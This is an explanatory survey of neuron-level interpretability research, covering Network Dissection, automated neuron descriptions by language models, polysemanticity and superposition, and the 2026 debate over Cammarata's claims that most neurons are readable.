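Galleries and synthetic images both need a person to interpret them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a score. They combined several datasets into one, called Broden, in which people or programs had labelled image regions with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. The score measures how much a unit's activation map overlaps the regions labelled as each concept.

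The program runs the network on all the images and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. It then compares the marked area with the labelled area for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover.

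Suppose a unit's marked area is 2,000 pixels, the area labelled "dog" is 3,000 pixels, and they share 800. Together they cover 2,000 + 3,000 − 800 = 4,200 pixels, so the IoU is 800/4,200, or 0.19. Dog makes up 40% of the marked area, and the unit has marked 27% of the dog. The actual method adds up the shared and combined areas over the whole dataset before dividing, so a close match in one image is not enough for a high score. The unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept, and counts as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

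This cut-off is low, since two 1,000-pixel areas pass it if they share 77 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The fixed 0.5% level also limits the score for concepts that fill large areas. If "sky" covers 20% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels, every one of them sky, its IoU is only 0.025 despite having no false detections.

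People mostly agreed with Network Dissection's labels for later layers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports a test on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters first identified units for which a human-written description was valid, including 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Raters then judged whether a label fitted most of the image patches that activated the unit. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted human labels 91% of the time and Network Dissection's labels 71% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%.

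Much of the gap in the early layers comes from Broden's vocabulary. It has only 47 textures and 11 colours, and the program cannot assign a concept missing from the list. For example, it gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that people described as "horizontal lines". A low score may therefore mean that a unit is hard to understand or that the list lacks the right word. Later methods dropped the list. Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks* (2024), describes image units without a fixed set of concepts.

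### Units against random directions

A unit can have an understandable gallery of top images without being a special part of the network. The activations of a layer with 256 units are a point in a 256-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis. Any other direction in that space corresponds to a weighted sum of the units, and a researcher can collect top images for that sum in the same way.

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and his colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random combinations of units. Both sets of images showed recognisable themes, and the researchers concluded that there was no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them. If this were true in general, labelling units would be as arbitrary as labelling random combinations.

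Bau and colleagues used their score to test the claim. They replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 combinations of those units, obtained by randomly rotating the activation space. The rotation loses no information and the next layer can undo it, so the rotated network gives exactly the same answers as the original.

Suppose unit a fires on dogs and unit b fires on lamps. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A dog that gave activations of 10 and 0 now gives 7.1 and 7.1, and a lamp that gave 0 and 10 now gives 7.1 and −7.1. The first combination responds equally to dogs and lamps, although the two numbers together still distinguish them.

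After the random rotation, Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts that matched at least one unit. When Bau and colleagues rotated the space gradually, the number fell as the rotation grew. Since the network's accuracy had not changed, they concluded that accuracy neither requires readable units nor automatically produces them.

The two findings can be reconciled because Network Dissection is a stricter test than looking at top images. Every direction has ten images that activate it most, and people are good at finding something that ten images share. A random direction is a mixture of units, so its top images may also share a theme because one of those units is extremely active on them. Network Dissection requires the marked areas to match a concept across the whole dataset. Its result is good evidence that the units in this layer were more readable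 than random directions, but a method that searched for readable directions might have found better ones. The test also covered only one layer of one network, with one list of concepts.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Text has no equivalent of Broden, and a fixed list of concepts would miss most of what a language model can represent. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and then to test the descriptions.

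*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the three steps of the process in detail. First, a program runs GPT-2 XL on 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and picks the five that activate the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives these excerpts with an activation value beside every token and writes a short description. In the second step, GPT-4 simulates the neuron by predicting, from the description alone, the activation for each token in new excerpts on a scale from 0 to 10. The third step calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

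The score can be high even when the simulator makes large errors. Suppose a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.88, even though the simulator missed one of the neuron's two responses.

Few of GPT-4's descriptions did this well. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. Human descriptions scored better than GPT-4's, so the low scores were partly due to GPT-4. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now attributes much of the problem to weak tools and recalls that even the project's most generous measure found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

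The weakness came partly from how the program presented the evidence. Lee and colleagues replaced the long column of tokens and numbers with normal text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the describer, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no clear difference.

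Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the Llama model discussed earlier. They collected each neuron's top examples from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text. Llama's gated neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so they gave each neuron two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron's activation was strongly positive on mentions of the east, as in "east coast", and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest.

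Choi and colleagues' main improvement was to generate 25 candidate descriptions for each end of a neuron's activation range and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the top excerpts included legal English, Russian and Italian. The candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" sounds plausible for almost any page of text, but it scored only 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. They also trained a small model to do the simulation with less compute, and trained the describer on its own best descriptions.

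On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. The expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, describing all 458,752 neurons in the model would take more than 27,000 hours. The automated process cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

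The figure of 0.61 depends heavily on the simulator, so it does not mean that Llama's neurons are four times as readable as GPT-2's. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a different simulator, the automated ones still scored higher than the expert's, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect its skill at matching patterns as well as the quality of the description. Choi and colleagues had trained theirs on descriptions from a similar source, and they warn that it could learn links between words and activations that a human reader would not see.

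### Descriptions that fail as predictions

People can rate a description highly even when it predicts a neuron's activations poorly. Five of the prompt study's authors rated GPT-4's descriptions of comparatively well-explained GPT-2 neurons while looking at the neurons' activations. With the original prompt, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5, but descriptions of the same kind of neuron had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The simulator was the weaker GPT-3.5, which probably lowered the score. The tasks also differed, because the raters could see which examples the description had to fit, while the simulator had to apply it to new text.

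*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 of the best descriptions from the GPT-2 project, drawn at random from about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that the description covered and put them into sentences. If the description was right, the neuron should fire on those words and phrases. The researchers also searched a large corpus for other text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it.

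The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. A neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One described as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not on "herself".

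Descriptions with these failures could still score highly because the original project tested each neuron on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this affects the score only if "2001" is in the sample. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Among the 300 neurons, the original score was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on the new test (−0.1), though all of these neurons had high original scores.

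Their test was strict in counting any positive activation as firing, however weak, while the descriptions summarised the strongest examples. Some of the missing 50% may therefore be weak activations with little effect on the network. That doesn't explain why there was no response to "Thursday" when the description predicted one.

Overly broad descriptions are a particular risk when most test excerpts are those that activate the unit most strongly. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't". The description "the word stop" fits all of its top excerpts. The mistake becomes visible only with a sentence such as "the bus will stop here", which will never be among the top excerpts because the unit doesn't fire on it. Choi and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their descriptions to debug Llama and found "bible" neurons that were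 active on text unrelated to the Bible.

All these methods describe what makes a unit fire, but the description may omit what the unit does next. OpenAI's summary mentions a neuron that activates on full stops. That neuron might raise the chance of a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and its triggers would look the same in either case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found an actual example in Llama, a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. It does so when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the text asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Transluce's description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John".

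### From one description to several modes

A single phrase describes a neuron poorly if the neuron responds to several kinds of text. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model first lists every pattern it can find in the excerpts that activate the neuron most. A second step splits the list into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups those with similar meanings. The model then writes a description for each group, tests how well it predicts the neuron's activations, and revises it, usually for about five rounds.

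In the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B they tested, they found an average of between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron. Revision raised the average score in layer 5 from 0.45 to 0.51, and gains in the other layers were similar or somewhat larger. The two versions differed only in the revision step, so this comparison shows that the feedback helps. The number of meanings is less certain because it comes from grouping phrases that a language model wrote when asked to include every plausible pattern. A model that listed more phrases, or a finer grouping, would give a higher number.

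In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead count a neuron's modes. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model from Alibaba. For each of a neuron's strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons it had influenced. They then grouped activations with similar connections, and called each group a mode.

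Suppose a neuron fires on both "Paris" and "Nairobi". The texts around the two words may have little in common, so a method that groups texts could report two meanings. But if the same earlier neurons for capital cities drive both activations, and the same later neurons use them to name a country, the neuron has one mode. If it also fires on "Paris" as a person's name, through different neurons and with different effects, it has a second mode. The number of modes therefore depends on how the network computes and uses the activation, and the modes are labeled after they are counted.

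By this measure, most neurons in Qwen had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They focused on activations in roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, because their other tests suggested that weaker activations contribute little to the model's performance. Their result is therefore about strong activations, and it can't be compared directly with NeuronScope's five meanings, which are based on a different model and definition.

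They also tested written descriptions that AI agents produced by running experiments on each neuron. Earlier systems had begun to work this way. The Bau Lab's course page *Automated Interpretability* describes MAIA, an agent for image networks that proposes inputs, looks at the activations, and then designs new experiments, with tools for creating and editing images. An agent like this can test "the bus will stop here" without having to find it in a dataset.

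In the first test, a judge model read a neuron's description and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easy, because a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random web page than from a passage about Utah. Even at 95% accuracy, the judge would also produce many false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. If the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, the judge will correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495.

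The second test measured whether a description captured the activations that matter for the model's predictions. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the predictions worse, and then put back activations that a simulator had predicted token by token from the description. In the high-activation range, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. The restorable damage may be less than the total. If ablation raised the error by 10 points and only 8 could be restored, the simulated activations would recover about 5.8. This is still a more demanding test than correlation, because an error in the simulated activations counts in proportion to how much it harms the model's predictions.

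In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that fit the corpus only by coincidence would be unlikely to produce such text. But text written to activate a neuron is unusual input, and Geirhos and colleagues' findings on synthetic images are a reason for caution about how much it reveals about the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

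The question about datasets also applies to the new results. In a short forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work, asked which texts it had used, and listed inputs on which the descriptions might fail. These include gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The post includes no experiments, so it isn't evidence that the descriptions fail on these inputs. But Bolukbasi and colleagues saw labels change between Wikipedia and books, which differ from each other less than a jailbreak differs from ordinary web text.

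## Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Some units are hard to describe because, even with plenty of examples, the things that activate them seem to have nothing in common. This problem is different from that of a description such as "the word stop", which fails because nobody tried the right test sentence.

The best-known case is unit 55 of layer 4e (4e:55) in InceptionV1, the image network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that this unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether cats and cars share some subtle visual pattern and concluded that they do not. The images they synthesised to activate the unit showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

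After thousands of hours studying single neurons, Olah and colleagues were convinced that most were understandable. But polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, limited how far they could reason about the network's weights. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit might mean that cats count as evidence for whatever the later unit detects, or that cars do, and the weight would be the same number in either case.

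Polysemanticity is something we observe in a unit, and it can have more than one cause. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one explanation. Polysemanticity can also occur when there are enough units for every feature. In the earlier example, the 45-degree rotation made dogs and lamps each affect both units, although there were still two units for two features.

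### Storing three features in two numbers

The superposition hypothesis starts from the fact that a layer with n units has room for at most n perpendicular directions. When features have perpendicular directions, reading one never picks up any of another. If there are more useful features than units, a layer that represents them all must use some directions that overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of others. Researchers call this interference.

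*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this in very small networks. The simplest case has three features and only two numbers in which to store them. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the network adds up the arrows of the features that are active. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products and applies a ReLU. In matrix notation, with the three arrows as the columns of W, this is

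x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

| Active features | Stored point | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes that interference. When two are active, the model recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

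Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. The alternative is to store two features perfectly, drop the third and always guess its average value. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, dropping one gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing gives a squared error of 0 when at most one feature is active, 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

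For features present 1% of the time, dropping one gives a loss of 0.0099 and sharing gives a loss of 0.00015, about 65 times less. The two losses are equal when p is one third, and sharing is worse for more common features. Sharing works well for rare features because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p, while the chance that two features are present at the same time shrinks with p squared. Sharing works even better in larger spaces. With thousands of dimensions, there are far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so any two features interfere only slightly.

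The two coordinates in this example would become neurons only if a nonlinear function acted on each of them separately. The example has no such function, so rotating all three arrows by the same angle would change the stored numbers but leave every output the same, and neither axis has any special meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer with such a function as having a privileged basis, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful.

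Adding that function also breaks the 120-degree arrangement. A ReLU on each coordinate turns the three arrows into (1, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, 0), so the third feature disappears. Two ReLU neurons can still store three features, but they need a different code. In one made-up version, a cat gives activations of (1, 0), a lamp gives (0, 1) and a car gives (1, 1). With h₁ and h₂ for the two activations, the next layer can read them as follows:

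cat = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
lamp = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)
car = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

The next layer identifies each object correctly when it appears alone. A cat next to a lamp produces (1, 1), which the next layer decodes as a car, but this causes few errors if cats and lamps rarely appear together.

The first neuron in this code fires on cats and cars, like 4e:55. The pairing is arbitrary, since the code would work just as well if cats and lamps swapped places and the neuron fired on lamps and cars. If real networks work like this, the list of things that activate a neuron gives almost no information about how those things are related. An analyst would first have to find the underlying directions, which sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

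### Evidence from language models

The toy model shows that superposition can be useful to a network. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of it in seven language models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, but they limited each probe to k neurons and tried various values of k for more than 100 properties. If a probe with one neuron does well, the property may have a dedicated neuron. If it takes several neurons, the model has spread the property across them.

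Gurnee and colleagues scored each probe by its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and its recall (the share of true cases it finds). As a detector of French, a neuron that fires only on French nouns has high precision but low recall, while one that fires on all French text and also on recipes has high recall but low precision. They note that a neuron with low precision may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than the property being tested, such as Romance languages rather than French. Most of the later dispute is about this ambiguity.

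In the early layers, they found neurons that fired on many unrelated short sequences of tokens, and combinations of neurons that detected one sequence much better than any single neuron could. Their main example was the phrase "social security". Suppose three neurons each fire on a different 1% of all phrases, and all three fire on "social security". Any one of them is a poor detector of the phrase, but if their other triggers are unrelated, all three fire together on only about one phrase in a million.

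A feature spread over several neurons is not proof of superposition alone, because a simple rotation has the same effect. The stronger argument is that there are far more meaningful phrases than neurons in a layer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so this holds even if only a tiny share of them are meaningful. The weights are a further clue. In toy models, superposition tends to produce large incoming weights and negative biases, which keep a neuron silent when interference is weak. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern much more in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest.

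The middle layers, by contrast, contained neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as being Python code. This finding is tentative, because showing that a neuron responds to exactly one thing would mean ruling out every other input. The choice of comparison text also matters. If a probe for politicians is trained only on politicians' names and random tokens, it may find a neuron for people in general, since few random tokens refer to people.

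This evidence therefore supports superposition mainly for short token sequences in early layers. It gives less support to the idea that neurons throughout a language model respond to arbitrary mixtures of features.

### Neurons that grow into related territory

In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had published the car-and-cat neuron, withdrew the original interpretation. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In this account, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training, then extends from those to others. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would find two triggers that seem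 unrelated.

Both accounts allow one neuron to respond to very different inputs. Under superposition, inputs share a neuron because they seldom interfere with each other. Under recursive generalization, they share it because a series of small steps connects them. Researchers who find those steps learn something about how the network groups its inputs.

The way ReLU units learn makes it plausible that one unit could come to respond to unrelated things. A unit that outputs zero on an input learns nothing from it, because small changes to the unit's weights leave the output at zero. So a unit can learn to respond to a new kind of input only if it already fires on some examples of that kind. Those first responses might be an accident of the random starting weights, so the old and new inputs need not be related in a way a person would recognise.

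A chain of associations is also easy to construct afterwards. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese technology press article, illustrates such a chain with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. With steps this loose, a person could probably connect almost any two objects. The evidence has to come from copies of the network saved at different stages of training, which show whether "diy" came after "iy" and before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports having watched neurons grow in this way, and says the pattern held everywhere he looked. A useful control would pair the starting pattern of one neuron with the final trigger of another and measure how often a judge can find an equally convincing path between them.

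### Rereading the two famous examples

Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, the team found that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays from fireboats all activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it. In this view, the older synthetic images showed whiskers and fur because ImageNet contains so many animal photographs that the procedure added animal details to whatever shape the unit preferred. The newer method keeps synthetic images closer to real photographs in how they activate the network.

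The new description, "V shape", contradicts the statement in *Zoom In* that cats and cars have no relevant pattern in common. The flames and fireboats support it, since "cat faces and car fronts" would not have predicted them. But it also has to account for the cat legs on the original list. And because "V shape" is broad, it matters how many V-shaped objects leave the unit inactive. The GPT-2 descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested had also looked convincing until someone checked the cases they should have covered.

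The name "superposition" in this field comes from the other famous example, a car detector in *Zoom In* that seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog units in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog units so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit reads that combination. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced the signal through the network, ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the supposed dog units detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Both dogs and cars fit this description when seen from the front.

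Hinton's family-tree network could similarly describe 24 people with only six units by encoding shared properties such as generation. "Faces the camera" is also a shared property, though it was not apparent from the label "dog".

Cammarata adds that *Zoom In* showed no other circuit of this type, that he never saw another, and that he knows of no other published example. The misreading removes what had been the main example from a real image network. One misread circuit does not refute the hypothesis, though, and it does not affect Gurnee and colleagues' results, which came from different networks and a different method.

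### Retraining InceptionV1

The rereading covers only two examples, but the original researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in InceptionV1's entire last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He calls 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer easily interpretable.

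If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features together, a network with the same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, should have had the same problem. Cammarata concludes that faults in the original architecture overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools made those layers look worse than they were. When he trains the original architecture again, the deep layers are still messy. He followed the least readable neurons through training and found that they came to respond to too wide a range of related things, rather than to unrelated ones.

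The tools changed along with the network, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The old network looked almost unreadable with the old tools. Leiphone reports that it looks much better with the new ones, though Cammarata still finds its deep layers messy. The improved network reaches 99–100% with the new tools. To see how much of the gain comes from the architecture, a researcher would also need to examine the improved network with the old tools and use judges who do not know which network they are looking at.

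The last layer is also where an image classifier has the least need for superposition. InceptionV1 has 1,024 units there and 1,000 categories to distinguish, so it could devote one unit to each category. The result is strong evidence that the original layer's mixtures were avoidable, but it cannot show what happens when a layer has to represent far more things than it has units.

### What should happen when a layer gets narrower

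The two accounts make different predictions about width. If superposition is the cause, removing units should make each remaining unit respond to more unrelated features. If neurons expand to cover related features, each remaining unit should respond to a broader category, such as one unit for all cars in place of several for different kinds of car. Adding units makes them more specific under either account, so distinguishing the accounts depends on whether the things that used to share a unit were related. Gurnee and colleagues saw some features gain dedicated neurons as language models grew and others divide into finer ones, which fits a mixture of both.

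Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that all of them were broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had coarser units, while the larger ones had many specific car neurons instead of a general one.

Leiphone describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut layer 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. He chose this layer because the network has no shortcut connections there, so no information could bypass the ten units. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles. Two others responded to round shapes.

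The growth account predicts this, but superposition may too. In the toy model, sharing units worked better than dropping features only when features were rare, with a probability below one third. Curves, edges and round shapes are common in photographs, so a network with only ten units might do best to keep ten broad features and drop the rest, even if it would use superposition for rare ones. A narrow layer late in the network, where features such as a particular breed of dog are active in few images, would be a harder test.

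Knowing which distinctions the narrow network can still make would also help. If the ten units only cover broader categories, later layers should have trouble telling apart curves at different angles. If later layers can still separate many more patterns than there are units, the units must represent those patterns in combination. The combinations could be meaningful, as in Hinton's network, or arbitrary, so a researcher would still have to examine what each unit contributes.

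### Counting jobs in a language model

Cammarata's claims about language models rest on different evidence and are stated in terms of poles. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two, and each can have its own function. Llama's neuron for the east and the Pacific Northwest, described earlier, is an example.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related extensions. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand about 2–4% of poles. They report similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

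Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately gives a higher share that represent one main thing than counting whole neurons. If 90% of poles represent one main thing and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles do so in only 81% of neurons. Even these neurons may represent two things, one for each sign. Counting poles separately is reasonable for someone who can see the sign of every activation, but the result does not mean that 90% of neurons represent one thing.

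The estimate also depends on who decides what counts as one job. Cammarata and his colleagues were judging their own hypothesis, and people who expect a connection are more likely to find one. The raters in Lee and colleagues' study, for example, approved GPT-2 descriptions of a kind that predicted activations poorly. A fairer audit would include fake neurons, made by mixing the top examples of two real ones, to see how often the judges find a single job in those as well.

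Cammarata thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than the exact figure. He writes that early reviewers felt "unanchored" without a rough number, and that the number depends on how similar two things, such as closely related idioms in two languages, must be to count as the same. But the 90% figure has become the most widely repeated part of the argument. On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test it in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, with results to follow.

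### The weak activations

The count depends heavily on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron that fires strongly on Donald Trump fires weakly on people connected with him and on MAGA hats. According to Cammarata, including weak activations adds more related topics but rarely turns a neuron into an arbitrary mixture. He also examined small samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

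Some apparently unrelated cases were errors of the tool. The Titanic neuron often fires just before the word "boat". The tool used only the text before the activation, so it missed the connection and counted these cases as a separate function.

Focusing on strong activations makes sense if weak ones hardly affect the model. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

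However, inneratom-ai points out that they kept all the activations in the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%, so the general finding still holds for this model. In a wider set of models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

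Average loss over ordinary text may still hide damage to rare features, which are the main concern of the superposition hypothesis. If a feature matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it adds 5 to the loss on that token, the average rises by just 0.0005. A model with an average loss of 2 could lose a hundred such features and its loss would rise by 2.5%. A feature stored across many neurons may also activate each of them only weakly, so a method that discards weak activations could remove evidence of superposition. A better check would measure the damage separately on rare words, obscure facts and unusual kinds of text.

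### From image networks to language models

Older results on language models were much less encouraging. Cammarata cites *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model. The study scored neurons from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models. Applying the new tools to the old one-layer model would show which of the two matters more. If its neurons remained unreadable, very small models might not be representative of large ones, or they might be where superposition is strongest.

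Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore have several unrelated triggers and still have a readable effect each time it fires. This is evidence against the idea that later layers constantly have to separate mixed signals from single neurons, but a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

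Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Gurnee's co-authors, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

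Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Knowing the main function of nearly every neuron would not necessarily explain how thousands of them together produce one answer. Cammarata accepts that some readers took his claims too far, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a narrower position. Linsefors expects well-trained language models near the limit of their capacity to compress features through superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The toy model only stores features and reads them back, but an MLP layer also computes with them. One of her arguments is that, with superposition everywhere, interference would become too strong, and correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. She also cites a Goodfire method that divides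 a model's weights into separate working parts, which found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLP layers.

Her other main reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and all of them add their output to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' output vectors would have to overlap with others even if every neuron had exactly one function.

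## How transformer architectures change what a neuron is

The neuron described in the first section turns one weighted sum into one number and passes that number to the next layer. Few neurons in current language models work this way, because several changes that made the models more accurate also altered what a neuron receives, how it calculates its activation and where its output goes.

### Memory cells in recurrent networks

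Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The most common kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. At each step, every memory cell c follows the rule

c ← f·c + i·n

Here n is a new value, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its own previous output. A cell could track whether the text is inside a quotation. At the opening quotation mark, f is 0 and both i and n are 1, so the cell becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f is 1 and i is 0, so the cell stays at 1 however long the quotation lasts. At the closing mark, both gates are 0, so the cell becomes 0.

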